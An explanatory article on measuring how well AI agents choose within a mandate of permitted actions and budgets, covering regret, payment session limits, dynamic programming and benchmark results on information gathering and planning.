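# Measuring how well AI agents choose within a fixed mandate of permitted actions and budgets

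## What does it mean for an agent to choose well inside a fixed mandate?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf. It can search, call other software and buy things, and it decides after each step what to do next. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Before an agent starts a task that needs substantial resources, the principal normally fixes which actions it may take and how much money, time or computation it may use. These permissions and budgets make up the agent's mandate.

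Software can check whether an agent stayed inside its mandate, a property called compliance. But most mandates permit many options, and some serve the principal much better than others. A shopping agent can buy a poor product within budget. A research agent can spend its whole allowance on data it did not need, or spend nothing and return with nothing. To distinguish these agents from better ones, an evaluator has to measure how well their permitted choices serve the principal.

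The limits of a mandate come from outside the agent. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, separates what an agent can do from what it has authority to do. Being technically able to send an email, spend money or delete a database does not give an agent permission to do so in pursuit of every goal. He treats authority as a feature of the relationship between agent and principal, and leaves it out of his description of the agent's internal workings.

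### Two payment mandates

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service that lets agents pay for data, web content and other software by themselves, often a few cents at a time. It became generally available on 18 August 2026, according to *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). Each agent pays from within a "payment session", which can carry a maximum spend and an expiry time. AWS says it has these limits because an agent may misread a response as permission to spend, or pay twice after an unexpected retry (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*). Before signing a payment, the service rejects any request that would exceed the session's budget. Deterministic code performs this check in the infrastructure, outside the language model.

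The sample code in AWS's *Create a payment session* opens a session with $100 and 60 minutes. The spending limit is optional. The expiry time is required and must be between 15 and 480 minutes, according to the manual for the R function *bedrockagentcore_create_payment_session*. AWS's *SessionLimits* shows that the spending limit has only one field, for the maximum amount, and none for what the money should achieve. The service's ready-made dashboards also focus on the payments themselves, with figures including the share of transactions that succeed and their average value.

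Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) allows much more detailed mandates. It uses the word more narrowly, to mean a digitally signed document that proves what someone has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the money. A user who will be away when the purchase happens signs "open" versions of both, which contain constraints. The agent later finds something to buy and signs "closed" versions for that specific purchase. The merchant and the payment companies then verify that the purchase meets every constraint they can see. The specification requires them to do this in deterministic code, even if they use language models elsewhere.

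AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists constraints on payments, including a total budget, a range for the amount, a set of allowed payees, a window of dates and a limit on repeat payments. Each has a pass-or-fail rule. A payment passes the budget constraint if the requested amount plus everything the agent has already spent under the mandate does not exceed the maximum.

The constraints on goods work in the same way. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example in which a user authorises one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one named kind of socks. Buying both pairs of shoes fails the check, as does buying red shoes without socks. Buying the socks with either pair of shoes passes, even if the user would have been far happier with the blue pair.

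In another of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The $1,000 limit translates directly into a constraint. "Close to the main stage" is harder, because version 0.2 defines only two constraints on a checkout, a list of merchants and a list of acceptable items. Developers may add constraint types, but each new type needs an algorithm for evaluating it. A developer could write one that accepts the first ten rows, but the tenth row would then pass just as the first does, although the user wanted to be as near as possible. Turning a preference into a constraint makes it enforceable but discards the ranking of acceptable options. This is not a defect in AP2, whose purpose is to prove authorisation and settle disputes, but it means that a valid AP2 receipt carries little information about whether the agent shopped well.

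### Ten dollars and three reports

In a small example, an agent may spend up to $10 on data. Report A costs $6 and is worth 9 to the principal, B costs $5 and is worth 7, and C costs $5 and is worth 6. Each report can be bought only once, the value of several reports is the sum of their values, and unspent money is worth nothing. Buying A with either of the others would cost $11, which is over the limit, so the agent has five permitted choices: nothing, A, B, C, or B and C together.

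| Purchase | Cost | Value to the principal | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | $10 | 13 | 0 |
| A | $6 | 9 | 4 |
| B | $5 | 7 | 6 |
| C | $5 | 6 | 7 |
| Nothing | $0 | 0 | 13 |

All five comply. The last column shows how far each falls short of the best.

To state this for agents in general takes a few definitions. An agent's policy is its rule, explicit or not, for choosing an action from what it has seen and what budget is left. Foster writes a policy as a function from histories of observations and actions to the next action. Nobody need have written the rule down; a language model that picks purchases case by case still has one in this sense. (A company's written rules for its agents are a separate matter.) A permitted policy is one that never leaves the mandate. Policy quality is the value a permitted policy is expected to produce for the principal, compared with other permitted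 policies. Write V(π) for the expected value of policy π, and π* for the best permitted policy. Then

Regret(π) = V(π*) − V(π).

Regret is never negative for a permitted policy, and it is zero only for a policy that does as well as the best one.

Two sensible-looking rules do badly here. An agent picks A whether it buys the most valuable report it can afford or the one with the most value per dollar, since A returns 1.50 per dollar against 1.40 for B and 1.20 for C. Either way, the agent has $4 left, which buys nothing. Both rules rate each report separately, without accounting for how buying it limits what the agent can buy next. With three reports, anyone can spot the mistake by listing the alternatives, but computing the best permitted policy for a long task with uncertain results is a field of study in its own right.

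Regret can also show where in a run an agent went wrong. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), which studies when language models should rely on imperfect partners, defines the regret of one decision as its excess expected cost if optimal decisions follow. Applied to value instead of cost, this definition gives the step regret of each opening move in the report example. Buying A first lowers the best achievable total from 13 to 9, a regret of 4. Buying B or C first has no regret because 13 is still achievable. Stopping immediately has a regret of 13. An agent that buys B and then stops therefore has no regret on its first move and a regret of 6 on its second.

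*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* divides each loss by the gap between the best and worst actions at that point, so that cases with different cost scales can be compared. This hides the absolute size of the loss. Stopping after B loses 6 out of a possible 6, and stopping at the outset loses 13 out of a possible 13, so both score 1, although the principal loses more than twice as much in the second case.

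All of these figures depend on what the principal values. Suppose each unspent dollar is worth one unit of value instead of none. Buying A now yields 9 plus the $4 left over, which is 13, the same as B and C. Buying nothing yields 10, so its regret falls from 13 to 3. If a saved dollar is worth any more than that, B and C are no longer the best purchase. The mandate and the list of compliant purchases are the same throughout. An evaluator who does not know what a saved dollar is worth to the principal cannot say which agent chose best, and principals often leave such preferences unclear.

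### Why compliance and quality need separate scores

Compliance is a property of a run, one complete attempt by an agent at a task. An auditor can establish it from the mandate and a record of what the agent did. Here the agent paid $6 and the limit was $10, so the run complied. To establish regret, the auditor also needs to know which options the agent passed over. If report C were unavailable, the same $6 purchase of A would be the best one possible, because A is better than B and buying both would still exceed the limit. The agent's regret would drop from 4 to 0, even though it had done nothing differently.

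A single compliant run also doesn't prove that the agent's policy is permitted. An agent that would buy A at any price, even $11, complies whenever A costs $6.

Many operators prevent overspending with a cap, a budget limit that software enforces by blocking further spending or ending the run, as AWS's session limit does. Suppose an agent with a $10 cap tries to buy A for $6 and then B for $5. The service signs the first payment and rejects the second. The run complies, the agent ends up with only A, and its attempt to overspend appears only among the rejected requests. Foster recommends this kind of arrangement. It may be intractable to prove that an agent that plans as it goes will never choose a forbidden action, so he would put the important limits in a small trusted mechanism outside the agent, which blocks the action whatever the agent proposes. He also writes, "An agent that satisfies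 safety constraints may still perform poorly." When the mechanism works, good and bad agents both get perfect scores for compliance.

An agent can stay within its budget and still choose poorly because it ignores the budget. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents make economic decisions under budgets, distinguishes budget compliance from budget conditioning, which means using the budget to guide the decision. For example, an agent that always buys report A and stops complies with any budget of $6 or more. With $6 to $9, it also chooses perfectly, but its regret is 4 with $10, 7 with $11 (enough for A and B), and 13 with $16 (enough for all three reports). A tester can detect this by changing the budget and checking whether the purchases change, but a single run with $8 would make the agent look flawless.

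For some tasks, it is reasonable to combine compliance and quality into one number. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests how well agents get the information they need from people before proposing a plan. It scores each plan with a loss between 0 and 1. A plan that nobody can carry out gets a loss of 1, and a feasible plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan. This rule suits the test because an impossible plan is useless to the person who asked for it.

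In the report example, the same rule gives a loss of 0 for buying B and C, and 4/13, about 0.31, for buying A. Oddly, it gives a loss of 1 both for buying nothing and for buying A and B for $11, which exceeds the budget. Averaging the losses over many runs hides even more. An agent that buys A in every run has an average loss of 4/13, and so does one that buys B and C in nine runs out of thirteen and overspends in the other four. The principal can tolerate the first agent's behavior but may have to switch off the second agent.

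Scoring compliance alone or value alone does no better. An agent that buys nothing gets a perfect compliance score, while an agent that ignores the limit and buys all three reports gets the highest value score, 22. Average spending is also a poor substitute because it favours agents that give up too soon, as *EcoAgent-Bench* points out. It is safer to report how often an agent complies and, separately, how good its permitted choices are. *XChoice* (2026) lists feasibility and regret separately among the metrics used in earlier tests of planning under a budget.

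### Good decisions and good outcomes

So far the agent has known what each report is worth. Now suppose a fourth seller offers report D for $10. D has a one-in-five chance of containing what the principal needs, in which case it is worth 40. Otherwise it is worthless. Its expected value is 0.2 × 40 = 8, while B and C give 13 for certain, so an agent that buys D has a regret of 5. Yet in one run out of five that agent delivers 40, about three times what the best permitted policy delivers, and a principal who saw only that run would want to keep the agent.

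The reverse also happens. Raise the chance that D is useful to one in two, and its expected value becomes 20. Now D is the right purchase, and half the time it leaves the principal with nothing. (Both sums assume a principal who cares only about the average result. For one who dislikes risk, the numbers attached to the outcomes have to reflect that.)

Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the same problem in insurance. A system has to send each new claim to either ordinary handling or specialised review before anyone knows whether the claimant will sue or an injury will get worse. If the insurer builds a test set by labelling each decision according to how the claim turned out, it will mark a sensible decision as an error when a claim that looked routine on all the available evidence deteriorates, and a careless decision as correct when a misrouted claim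 happens to settle quietly. An AI system can then score well by reproducing decisions that were merely lucky. Labels from expert reviewers avoid this fault, but they take up senior people's time, and two experts may label the same claim differently.

Helzner thinks evaluators should still treat outcomes as evidence, and that poor agreement with carefully made labels is a bad sign. They can also ask, he argues, whether the decision-maker combined its information and preferences according to some standard, which someone must first state. His example is subjective expected utility, under which the decision-maker gives each possible consequence a probability and a value, then chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. Regret similarly uses expected value to the principal as its standard, so the evaluator must supply the probabilities and values before calculating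 it.

### What the agent could have known

An evaluation also has to specify which probabilities it uses, because someone looking back on a run knows whether D was useful, while the agent did not know when it chose. Foster defines regret as the gap between an agent's performance and that of an optimal policy "with full information". For report D at its original odds, such a policy would buy D in the one case out of five where it is worth 40 and otherwise buy B and C, for an expected value of 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 13 = 18.4.

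No agent can match that without knowing the outcomes in advance. An agent that buys B and C every time, which is the best it can do with what it knows, falls 5.4 short, and one that gambles on D falls 10.4 short. Measured against the best permitted policy, which uses the same observations as the agent, their shortfalls are 0 and 5. Regret here always means this second, foresight version.

The choice of yardstick does not affect which agent does better on a single task, since the two agents are 5 apart by either yardstick. It matters when an evaluator compares tasks. If agents are measured with hindsight, a task full of unpredictable events will look like one they handle badly, even if every agent handles it as well as anyone could.

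Even when an agent is judged by foresight, the fair comparison includes what it could have found out within its mandate, not just what it did find out. Suppose the seller of D offers a free sample that reveals whether the report is useful, and the mandate permits the agent to look at it. The best permitted policy is then to look first, which has an expected value of 18.4, so an agent that chooses B and C without looking has a regret of 5.4.

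*From Questions to Decisions* measures the loss from not knowing a fact without using probabilities. It uses minimax regret, a criterion it traces to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, which takes the worst-case loss under the safest plan, the plan that keeps that loss smallest. For report D, the worst case for buying B and C is that D was useful, so the principal gets 13 out of a possible 40, a loss of about 0.68. The worst case for buying D is a total loss. Buying B and C is therefore the safest plan, and the loss assigned to the missing fact is 0.68, whether D had one chance in five of being useful or one in a thousand. This method is convenient when nobody can defend a probability, but it can greatly exaggerate the importance of the missing fact when a defensible probability is available.

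An agent can be uncertain about how much of its budget a step will use, as well as what the step will achieve. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) studies agents that answer questions under one limit on tool calls and another on output tokens, the units of text that a language model produces. Before taking a step, such an agent does not know what evidence it will find, how good the final answer will be, or exactly how many tokens the step will use. The control system therefore decides using an estimate and subtracts the actual usage from the budget afterwards. If a step estimated at 500 tokens uses 900, the overrun alone does not make the choice a bad one. An evaluator would have to check whether 500 was a reasonable estimate at the time.

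### Limited thinking

Even an agent with all the facts may lack the time or computing power to work out what follows from them. The economist Herbert Simon built a theory of choice, now called bounded rationality, around this limitation. An early draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953) counts the set of alternatives open to choice among the "givens" of a decision, which the chooser takes as fixed and does not calculate. A mandate is a given in this sense. The 1955 version sets out to replace the all-calculating "economic man" with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms really have. People with such limits often satisfice, Simon's later word for searching until they find something good enough.

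Foster applies the idea to AI agents. He argues that an agent generally cannot compute the best course over all possible futures, so an evaluator may have to judge its decisions by the information, time and resources it had when it made them. An agent that fails at its goal may still have behaved correctly. He adds that agents also decide how much computation, money and human attention to use in making a decision, which matters a great deal when they have budgets.

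Working out the best purchase can use up money the agent needs to make it. Suppose the agent must spend $1 of its $10 on computing to find out which of the three reports to buy. The best purchase is B and C, which together cost $10, but the agent now has $9 and the best it can afford is A. It therefore seems reasonable for this agent to skip the calculation and buy A by a rule of thumb. With thirty reports on sale, there are more than a billion possible combinations, so the agent has to use some rule of thumb.

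Regret does not account for this. It compares the agent's choice with the best permitted policy given what the agent could observe, but "buy B and C" is a permitted policy whether or not the agent could have discovered it, so an agent that buys A still has a regret of 4. An alternative, which Foster also discusses, is the satisficing criterion, which counts any result above a set threshold as correct. A threshold of 8 would pass both A and the pair B and C. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and the result is again a yes or a no, which leaves out the difference between 9 and 13.

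The right standard of comparison depends on who is asking. A principal deciding whether to pay for a more capable agent wants to know about the 4, avoidable or not, because a better agent might recover it. A developer who wants to know whether the present agent uses its computing power well learns more by comparing it with a reference strategy that runs on the same budget. A reference strategy is a good strategy used as the standard when the best one is unknown.

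## How is quality measured when the best permitted policy can be computed?

An evaluator who wants an agent's exact regret needs to know what the best permitted policy would achieve. In a small task, a computer can work this out backwards from the end, a method called dynamic programming. Let h be the history, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far, and let b be the budget it has left. V*(h, b) is the highest expected value the agent can still achieve from there:

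V*(h, b) = max E[ r + V*(h′, b − c) ],

where the maximum runs over the permitted actions the agent can afford. Here r is the value an action produces immediately, c is its cost, h′ is the history after it, and E averages over chance. At the end of the task V* is zero, because nothing is left to gain. The program first computes V* for every situation one step from the end, then for every situation two steps from the end, and so on back to the start.

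*The Right Solver at the Right Time* (2026) proves, by induction on the remaining budget, that a recursion of this kind yields an optimal policy. The policy cannot overspend because the recursion maximizes only over actions that cost at most b. When an action's cost is uncertain, *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) allows the action only if its highest possible cost fits within the remaining budget.

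Advertising gives a compact case. *Budget Optimization for Sponsored Search* (2012) applies the recursion to an advertiser who bids for clicks in a series of auctions. If the bid is at least the market price, the advertiser gets the click and pays the market price. Otherwise it keeps its money. Suppose an agent has $3 and three auctions, and that each time the price is $1 or $3 with equal odds. The expected number of clicks under the best policy is then:

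| Auctions left | $1 left | $2 left | $3 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.375 | 1.625 |

The last entry comes from comparing two opening bids. A bid of $3 always wins the first click. Half the time the click costs $1, leaving $2 for two more auctions, which yield 1 more click on average. The other half it costs $3 and leaves nothing. The average total is 1.5 clicks. A bid of $1 wins only if the click costs $1, so half the time it yields an average of 1 + 1 = 2 clicks. The other half, the agent still has $3 for the two remaining auctions, which yield 1.25 clicks on average. The average total is 1.625 clicks, so the lower bid is better.

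The best bid depends on how much money is left, so a good policy must track spending. McMahan and Zhu show that policies that don't track it can be arbitrarily poor, even in a problem with two actions and two steps. A policy that ignores spending has to be too cautious or risk exceeding the limit.

### Where in a run the regret arises

The expression inside the maximum is the value of taking one particular action and then playing as well as possible. Call it Q*(h, b, a). The step regret of action a is

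δ(h, b, a) = V*(h, b) − Q*(h, b, a).

Opening with a $3 bid has a step regret of 1.625 − 1.5 = 0.125.

Step regrets add up to total regret. Take first a task without chance. The step regret at step t is V* before the action, minus the value the action produced, minus V* after it. When the evaluator adds these up over a run, every V* in the middle appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancels. What remains is V* at the start minus everything the agent actually earned. *Projected Distillation* (2026) gives this telescoping proof for language models that write one token at a time. With chance, the situation after an action can turn out better or worse than its expectation, but these surprises average to zero, so

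Regret(π) = E[ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T ],

averaged over the runs that the agent's own policy π produces. *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (2021) has a version for decision processes with random transitions.

Two bidding agents illustrate the identity. The first always bids everything it has. It loses 0.125 on its opening bid in every run and nothing afterwards. The second always bids $1, which is a best bid until the last auction. If the first two prices were both $3, it reaches that auction with $3 left and still bids $1, for an expected 0.5 clicks instead of 1. This happens in a quarter of runs, so its regret is also 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Both agents average 1.5 clicks, so comparing their totals would show no difference, and testing only opening bids would miss the second agent's error. The step regrets show that the first agent should hold money back early and the second should spend what it has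 left at the end.

### Budgets that hold in every run and budgets that hold on average

All of this assumes the spending limit applies to every run, but much of the mathematical literature uses a looser limit. A Markov decision process is a model in which each action brings a reward and leads to a new state with fixed probabilities. In the standard constrained version, described in Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Routledge), the policy must keep its *expected* total cost within the budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same formulation and notes that a policy can meet this constraint and still take isolated unsafe actions.

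An agent's regret can differ greatly depending on whether its budget limit applies on average or to every run. Suppose the budget is $5 and the only thing for sale is a $10 dataset worth 8 to the principal. If the limit applies on average, the agent can toss a coin and buy the dataset on heads, spending $5 on average for an expected value of 4. If the limit applies to every run, it can buy nothing. An agent that buys nothing therefore has a regret of 4 under the first limit and 0 under the second. An evaluator who uses a standard solver may penalize the agent for a loss it had no permission to avoid.

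An average limit makes sense for a company that runs thousands of small tasks from one account and cares about the monthly bill. It is wrong for a payment session with a fixed maximum. McMahan and Zhu give the example of a fuel tank, since "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". An evaluator can't fix the problem by lowering the average budget until no run overspends, because McMahan and Zhu prove that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

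*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) requires the budget to hold within each run. But McMahan and Zhu object that a violation merely ends the run and the agent keeps what it earned before, so overspending on the final step can be worthwhile. The optimum computed for a task with such a cap may therefore not be a permitted policy. To prevent this, the solver has to remove actions that would exceed the remaining budget, as the recursion above does.

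### What information is worth

Looking something up is also an action. Its value of information is the best expected value after the lookup, averaged over what it might reveal, minus the best expected value without it. A single decision-maker normally cannot lose from a free lookup, because it can ignore the result. When a lookup costs money, the agent should do it if the value of information exceeds the price.

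*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), which builds training tasks around problems that a program has already solved, contains a clear failure. An agent could pay to inspect 14 options before picking one. An untrained model found the leading option early, inspected all the others too, and paid 134 in total for a net result of −40.71. After training, the model stopped at eight inspections costing 27, picked the same option, and netted 66.29. The extra 107 bought nothing. (Strictly, that is hindsight. The extra inspections were mistakes because an option good enough to repay them was unlikely, which the trained model gave as its reason for stopping.)

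Scoring each look on its immediate benefit avoids the full recursion, but it can undervalue pieces of information that are useful only together. Suppose an agent has to say whether two hidden coins, each tossed fairly, show the same face. Seeing both coins settles the question, but seeing only one leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, so valuing one look at a time would never justify spending any of the budget on the first look.

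In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) built a small world where this difference can be measured. The agent has to name a hidden target and can first consult tools, each with a price and a known reliability. A program computes the best policy exactly by tracking the probability of each target, the number of calls left and the remaining budget. Models rewarded for the final result made decisions closest to this policy, while models rewarded for immediate progress after each call came closest to the one-look-ahead rule. The same split appeared when they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on tools described in ordinary English. A score based on immediate gains can therefore favour a short-sighted agent over a better one, and training on that score can make an agent short-sighted.

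### When a free look does harm

Free information cannot hurt an agent unless looking changes what the agent can do next. This exception makes a good test of planning. For example, opening a message can send a read receipt, and running a one-shot laboratory test uses up the sample. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, built 60 small worlds around this exception and scored language models in them by exact step regret.

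Each world is a short story with stated probabilities. The agent may read two or three records, then travels back in time once and tries to make the story end well. Under the "lock" rule, whatever it has read stays true after it travels back. Under the "info" rule, used as a control, reading gives the agent information without fixing what happens. The prompts for the two rules differ in one paragraph.

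In one world, a dance troupe needs a golden dragon head for a parade. The head had to go on the troupe's van on Saturday, but people forget to load it 7 times in 10. The troupe must also gather at the right gate, which is equally likely to be east or west. The agent can go back to Saturday morning, load the head onto the van, and tell the troupe which gate to use. Before going back, it can read the parade notice, which names the gate, and look at a photo of the community hall taken after the van left.

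The best policy is to read the notice, leave the photo alone, go back and load the head. It succeeds every time. An agent that reads nothing can still load the head but has to guess the gate, so it succeeds half the time. If the agent looks at the photo first, it sees the head still on its stand with probability 0.7. Seeing it there fixes that fact, so the agent can no longer load the head and the task is lost. With probability 0.3 the head is gone from the stand, and the agent can still read the notice and succeed. The look therefore lowers the agent's chance of success from 100% to 30%, even though it was permitted and used none of its budget. Under the lock rule, this is a step regret of 0.7, even in the three runs out of ten where the photo shows that the head is gone and the dance goes ahead. Under the info rule, the same look has no regret.

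In 30 of the 60 worlds the agent should leave one record, the trap, unread. In another 15 it must read a key record to do well. In the last 15 a record locks something but is worth reading anyway. This mix prevents an agent from scoring well just by reading less. In the trap worlds, an agent that never read anything would succeed 66% of the time, compared with 90% for the best policy. An agent that read the trap first and then played perfectly would succeed 41% of the time.

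Zhang tested five models in 20,520 runs. Each model played every world 12 times in each condition it faced. The table covers the 30 trap worlds under the lock rule. The last two columns show how often the models read the trap after Zhang added a reminder.

| Model | Read the trap | Success | Average regret | Trap reads, reminder in the rule | Trap reads, reminder on every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
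| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% | 0.016 | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% | 0.107 | 14% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% | 0.170 | 27% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% | 0.242 | 27% | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% | 0.449 | 71% | 70% |
| Best policy | 0% | 91% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The regret column comes from adding up step regrets, and the success column comes from the outcomes of the stories. For every model, average regret is within about two points of the gap between the model's success rate and the best policy's, as the telescoping identity predicts. Sonnet's success rate, for example, is 24 points below the best policy's, and its average regret is 0.242, or 24.2 points.

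For Haiku, Luna and Sonnet, at least 97% of the regret came from the reads. Their regret was below 0.001 under the info rule, so they handled the stories well when reading was harmless. They also understood the lock. After a trap read had blocked the change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted it. Sonnet attempted it in about two fifths of cases, but only when no plan could still succeed, and it nearly always wrote that the attempt would fail.

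The models failed to apply the rule before looking. In a story about framing a grandfather's scrolls, Haiku worked out that travelling at once would succeed with a probability of about 0.6, and it described how an unfavourable photo would ruin the task. Looking first was worth only 0.3, but Haiku looked first without comparing the two options.

The reminder was one sentence, saying that "reading a record can make some changes impossible", which the models could already deduce from the rule. Placing it once in the rule removed about a third of Luna's trap reads and half of Haiku's and Sonnet's. Attaching it to every record, including the harmless ones, removed nearly all the trap reads, and notes naming exactly what each record locked did no better. The models still read the records they needed in these worlds. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did not benefit from any version. Zhang suggests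 that deployed agents might also do better with warnings in each tool's description than with one warning at the top of the prompt, but did not test this.

Sonnet does worse than Haiku in these worlds because of one type of decision, and a well-placed sentence nearly removes the fault. Success rates alone would have shown only that Sonnet does worse.

### Gathering enough information and still deciding badly

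Zhang's models mostly went wrong while gathering information, but on larger problems the greater difficulty can come afterwards. *AlgoWorlds* (Xu, Wang and Meng, 2026) hides 120 optimisation problems behind information tools and presents each through two different sets of tools, making 240 worlds. In a fleet problem, for example, the agent must assign delivery jobs to vehicles, and has to query separate tools for job sizes, vehicle capacities, route prices and the fixed cost of putting each vehicle on the road. Every query uses part of an access budget, which is always too small to get all the information but large enough to get what the agent needs. The agent then submits one decision.

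Xu and colleagues use an exact algorithm to find the best decision for each problem, and include the problem in the test only if a second, independently written algorithm gives the same result. They can therefore check separately whether a decision satisfies the constraints, whether it is optimal, and whether the agent had bought enough information to determine the optimum. They tested seven language models from mid-2026, running each three times on each world.

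| Model | Met the constraints | Had enough information | Optimal | Optimal among runs with enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 81.5% | 38.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 89.9% | 38.2% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.1% | 86.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.8% | 79.7% | 26.4% | 29.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 64.6% | 83.3% | 24.9% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.9% | 79.6% | 16.1% | 17.8% |
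| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 48.9% | 37.9% | 5.4% | 3.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol bought enough information in nine out of ten runs, but in more than half of those it submitted a workable but suboptimal decision. In one transit problem, it chose a route with less travel time than the optimal route but much higher transfer costs, so the route's total cost was 63.3% above the minimum.

Counting only optimal decisions as successes is a harsh standard, because a near miss counts as a failure just as a very bad decision does. Xu and colleagues also give a graded score, with 1 for the optimum and 0 for a mediocre reference decision or anything worse. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.75 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.73, so their typical loss was much smaller than a 38% success rate suggests. A principal choosing between agents would care more about the graded score, which is close to regret rescaled for each problem.

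The figures for sufficient information only approximately separate gathering information from deciding. Multiplying the columns for Opus shows that runs with enough information account for about 30 of its 38.6 percentage points. The other 9 came from the 18.5% of runs classed as lacking enough information, so Opus found the optimum in nearly half of those, more often than when it had enough information. Perhaps these runs fell mostly on easy problems, or Opus could rule out options without knowing every detail. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of sufficient facts may not cover every way of finding the optimum. For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, hardly any optimal decisions came from runs classed as uninformed.

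Results also varied widely by problem type. Four models found the optimum every time when they had to choose a set of tickets that exactly covered a list of requirements, but no model found it on more than 1.4% of transit route problems. The exact algorithm for the ticket problem has the worse theoretical running time, so computational complexity alone does not predict how hard a problem is for language models. An average over ten such problem types depends heavily on which ten the designers picked.

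### The price of an unasked question

The 43 planning tasks in *From Questions to Decisions* include routing vehicles and scheduling nurses. The agent needs some facts that are missing from its records and known only to an operator, who is usually simulated. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so asking "when does vehicle 1 have to be back?" may reveal a deadline, but asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

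A solver measures how much each hidden fact matters by its minimax regret, which can differ sharply from how important the fact sounds. In a candy-blending task, the best profit at current prices is $2,800. An outdated price for glucose syrup in the records makes the profit appear to be $3,250, but the best blend is the same at either price, so not knowing the current price causes no regret. An outdated price for maltose, another ingredient, does change the blend, and not knowing the current price causes a regret of 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1.

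The value of a question also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, learning one vehicle's early return time is worth 0.353 to an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 to one that knows all the other hidden facts. Learning of a 25-minute limit on each ride is worth 0 to the first agent and 0.141 to the second, so no fixed ranking of questions can be right for both.

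To check whether agents ask about what matters, the test includes "twins", facts that resemble relevant ones but do not affect the best plan. The table shows how much of each kind of fact the models learned before submitting their first plan. It also compares the loss of that plan with the loss when the same model received every hidden fact at the start.

| Model | Loss when it had to ask | Loss when told everything | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
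|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

Most of the loss came from failing to find things out. Asking more questions did not necessarily help. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per run and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. It asked questions without working out which answers could change its plan.

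These losses come mainly from plans that could not be carried out. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan failed this way in 58% of tasks, and each failure counts as a loss of 1, which accounts for nearly all of its 0.60 loss. Agents could revise a rejected plan twice, and losses then fell to between 0.42 and 0.62. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which hardly asked anything, improved from 0.98 to 0.62, so scoring only the final plan would have hidden how poorly it asked.

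The choice of simulated operator also affects the results. In 79 sessions with human operators, 43% of replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. With an ordinary language model as the operator, only 7% did, which makes recovering from a wrong plan easier than it would be with people. The main results use a simulated operator tuned to match the human sessions.

Well-informed agents chose badly in AlgoWorlds, but in *From Questions to Decisions* agents chose well once they had the facts. One likely reason is that agents in *From Questions to Decisions* could write a model of the problem and run optimisation software on it, while those in AlgoWorlds had only information tools. Xu and colleagues expect that code execution or a solver might raise their scores. The AI models and problems also differed, so the comparison can't show that the tools explain the difference,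 but it is a reason not to treat the 38.6% in AlgoWorlds as a limit on what an agent with ordinary software could do.

### Where exact measurement breaks down

The recursion needs a value for every situation the agent could reach. With 20 possible actions at each of ten steps, there are more than ten trillion sequences of actions, even without counting random outcomes. Solvers can merge situations that have the same possible futures, which is why the auction table records only the money and auctions left. Few situations can be merged when an agent browses the web, because almost any page it has read might matter later.

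McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under a budget that no run may exceed is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. The three-report purchase was a tiny instance of this problem. Finding the best policy is easier when prices come in coarse units such as whole dollars, because fewer totals are possible. With two or more separate budgets, even a guaranteed approximation is NP-hard to find in general.

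An evaluator can sometimes measure quality without a proven optimum. The solver could not finish the two largest tasks in *From Questions to Decisions*, so the regret for each hidden fact is known only to within a range, and the score compares plans with the best known solution. This works as long as the range is narrow.

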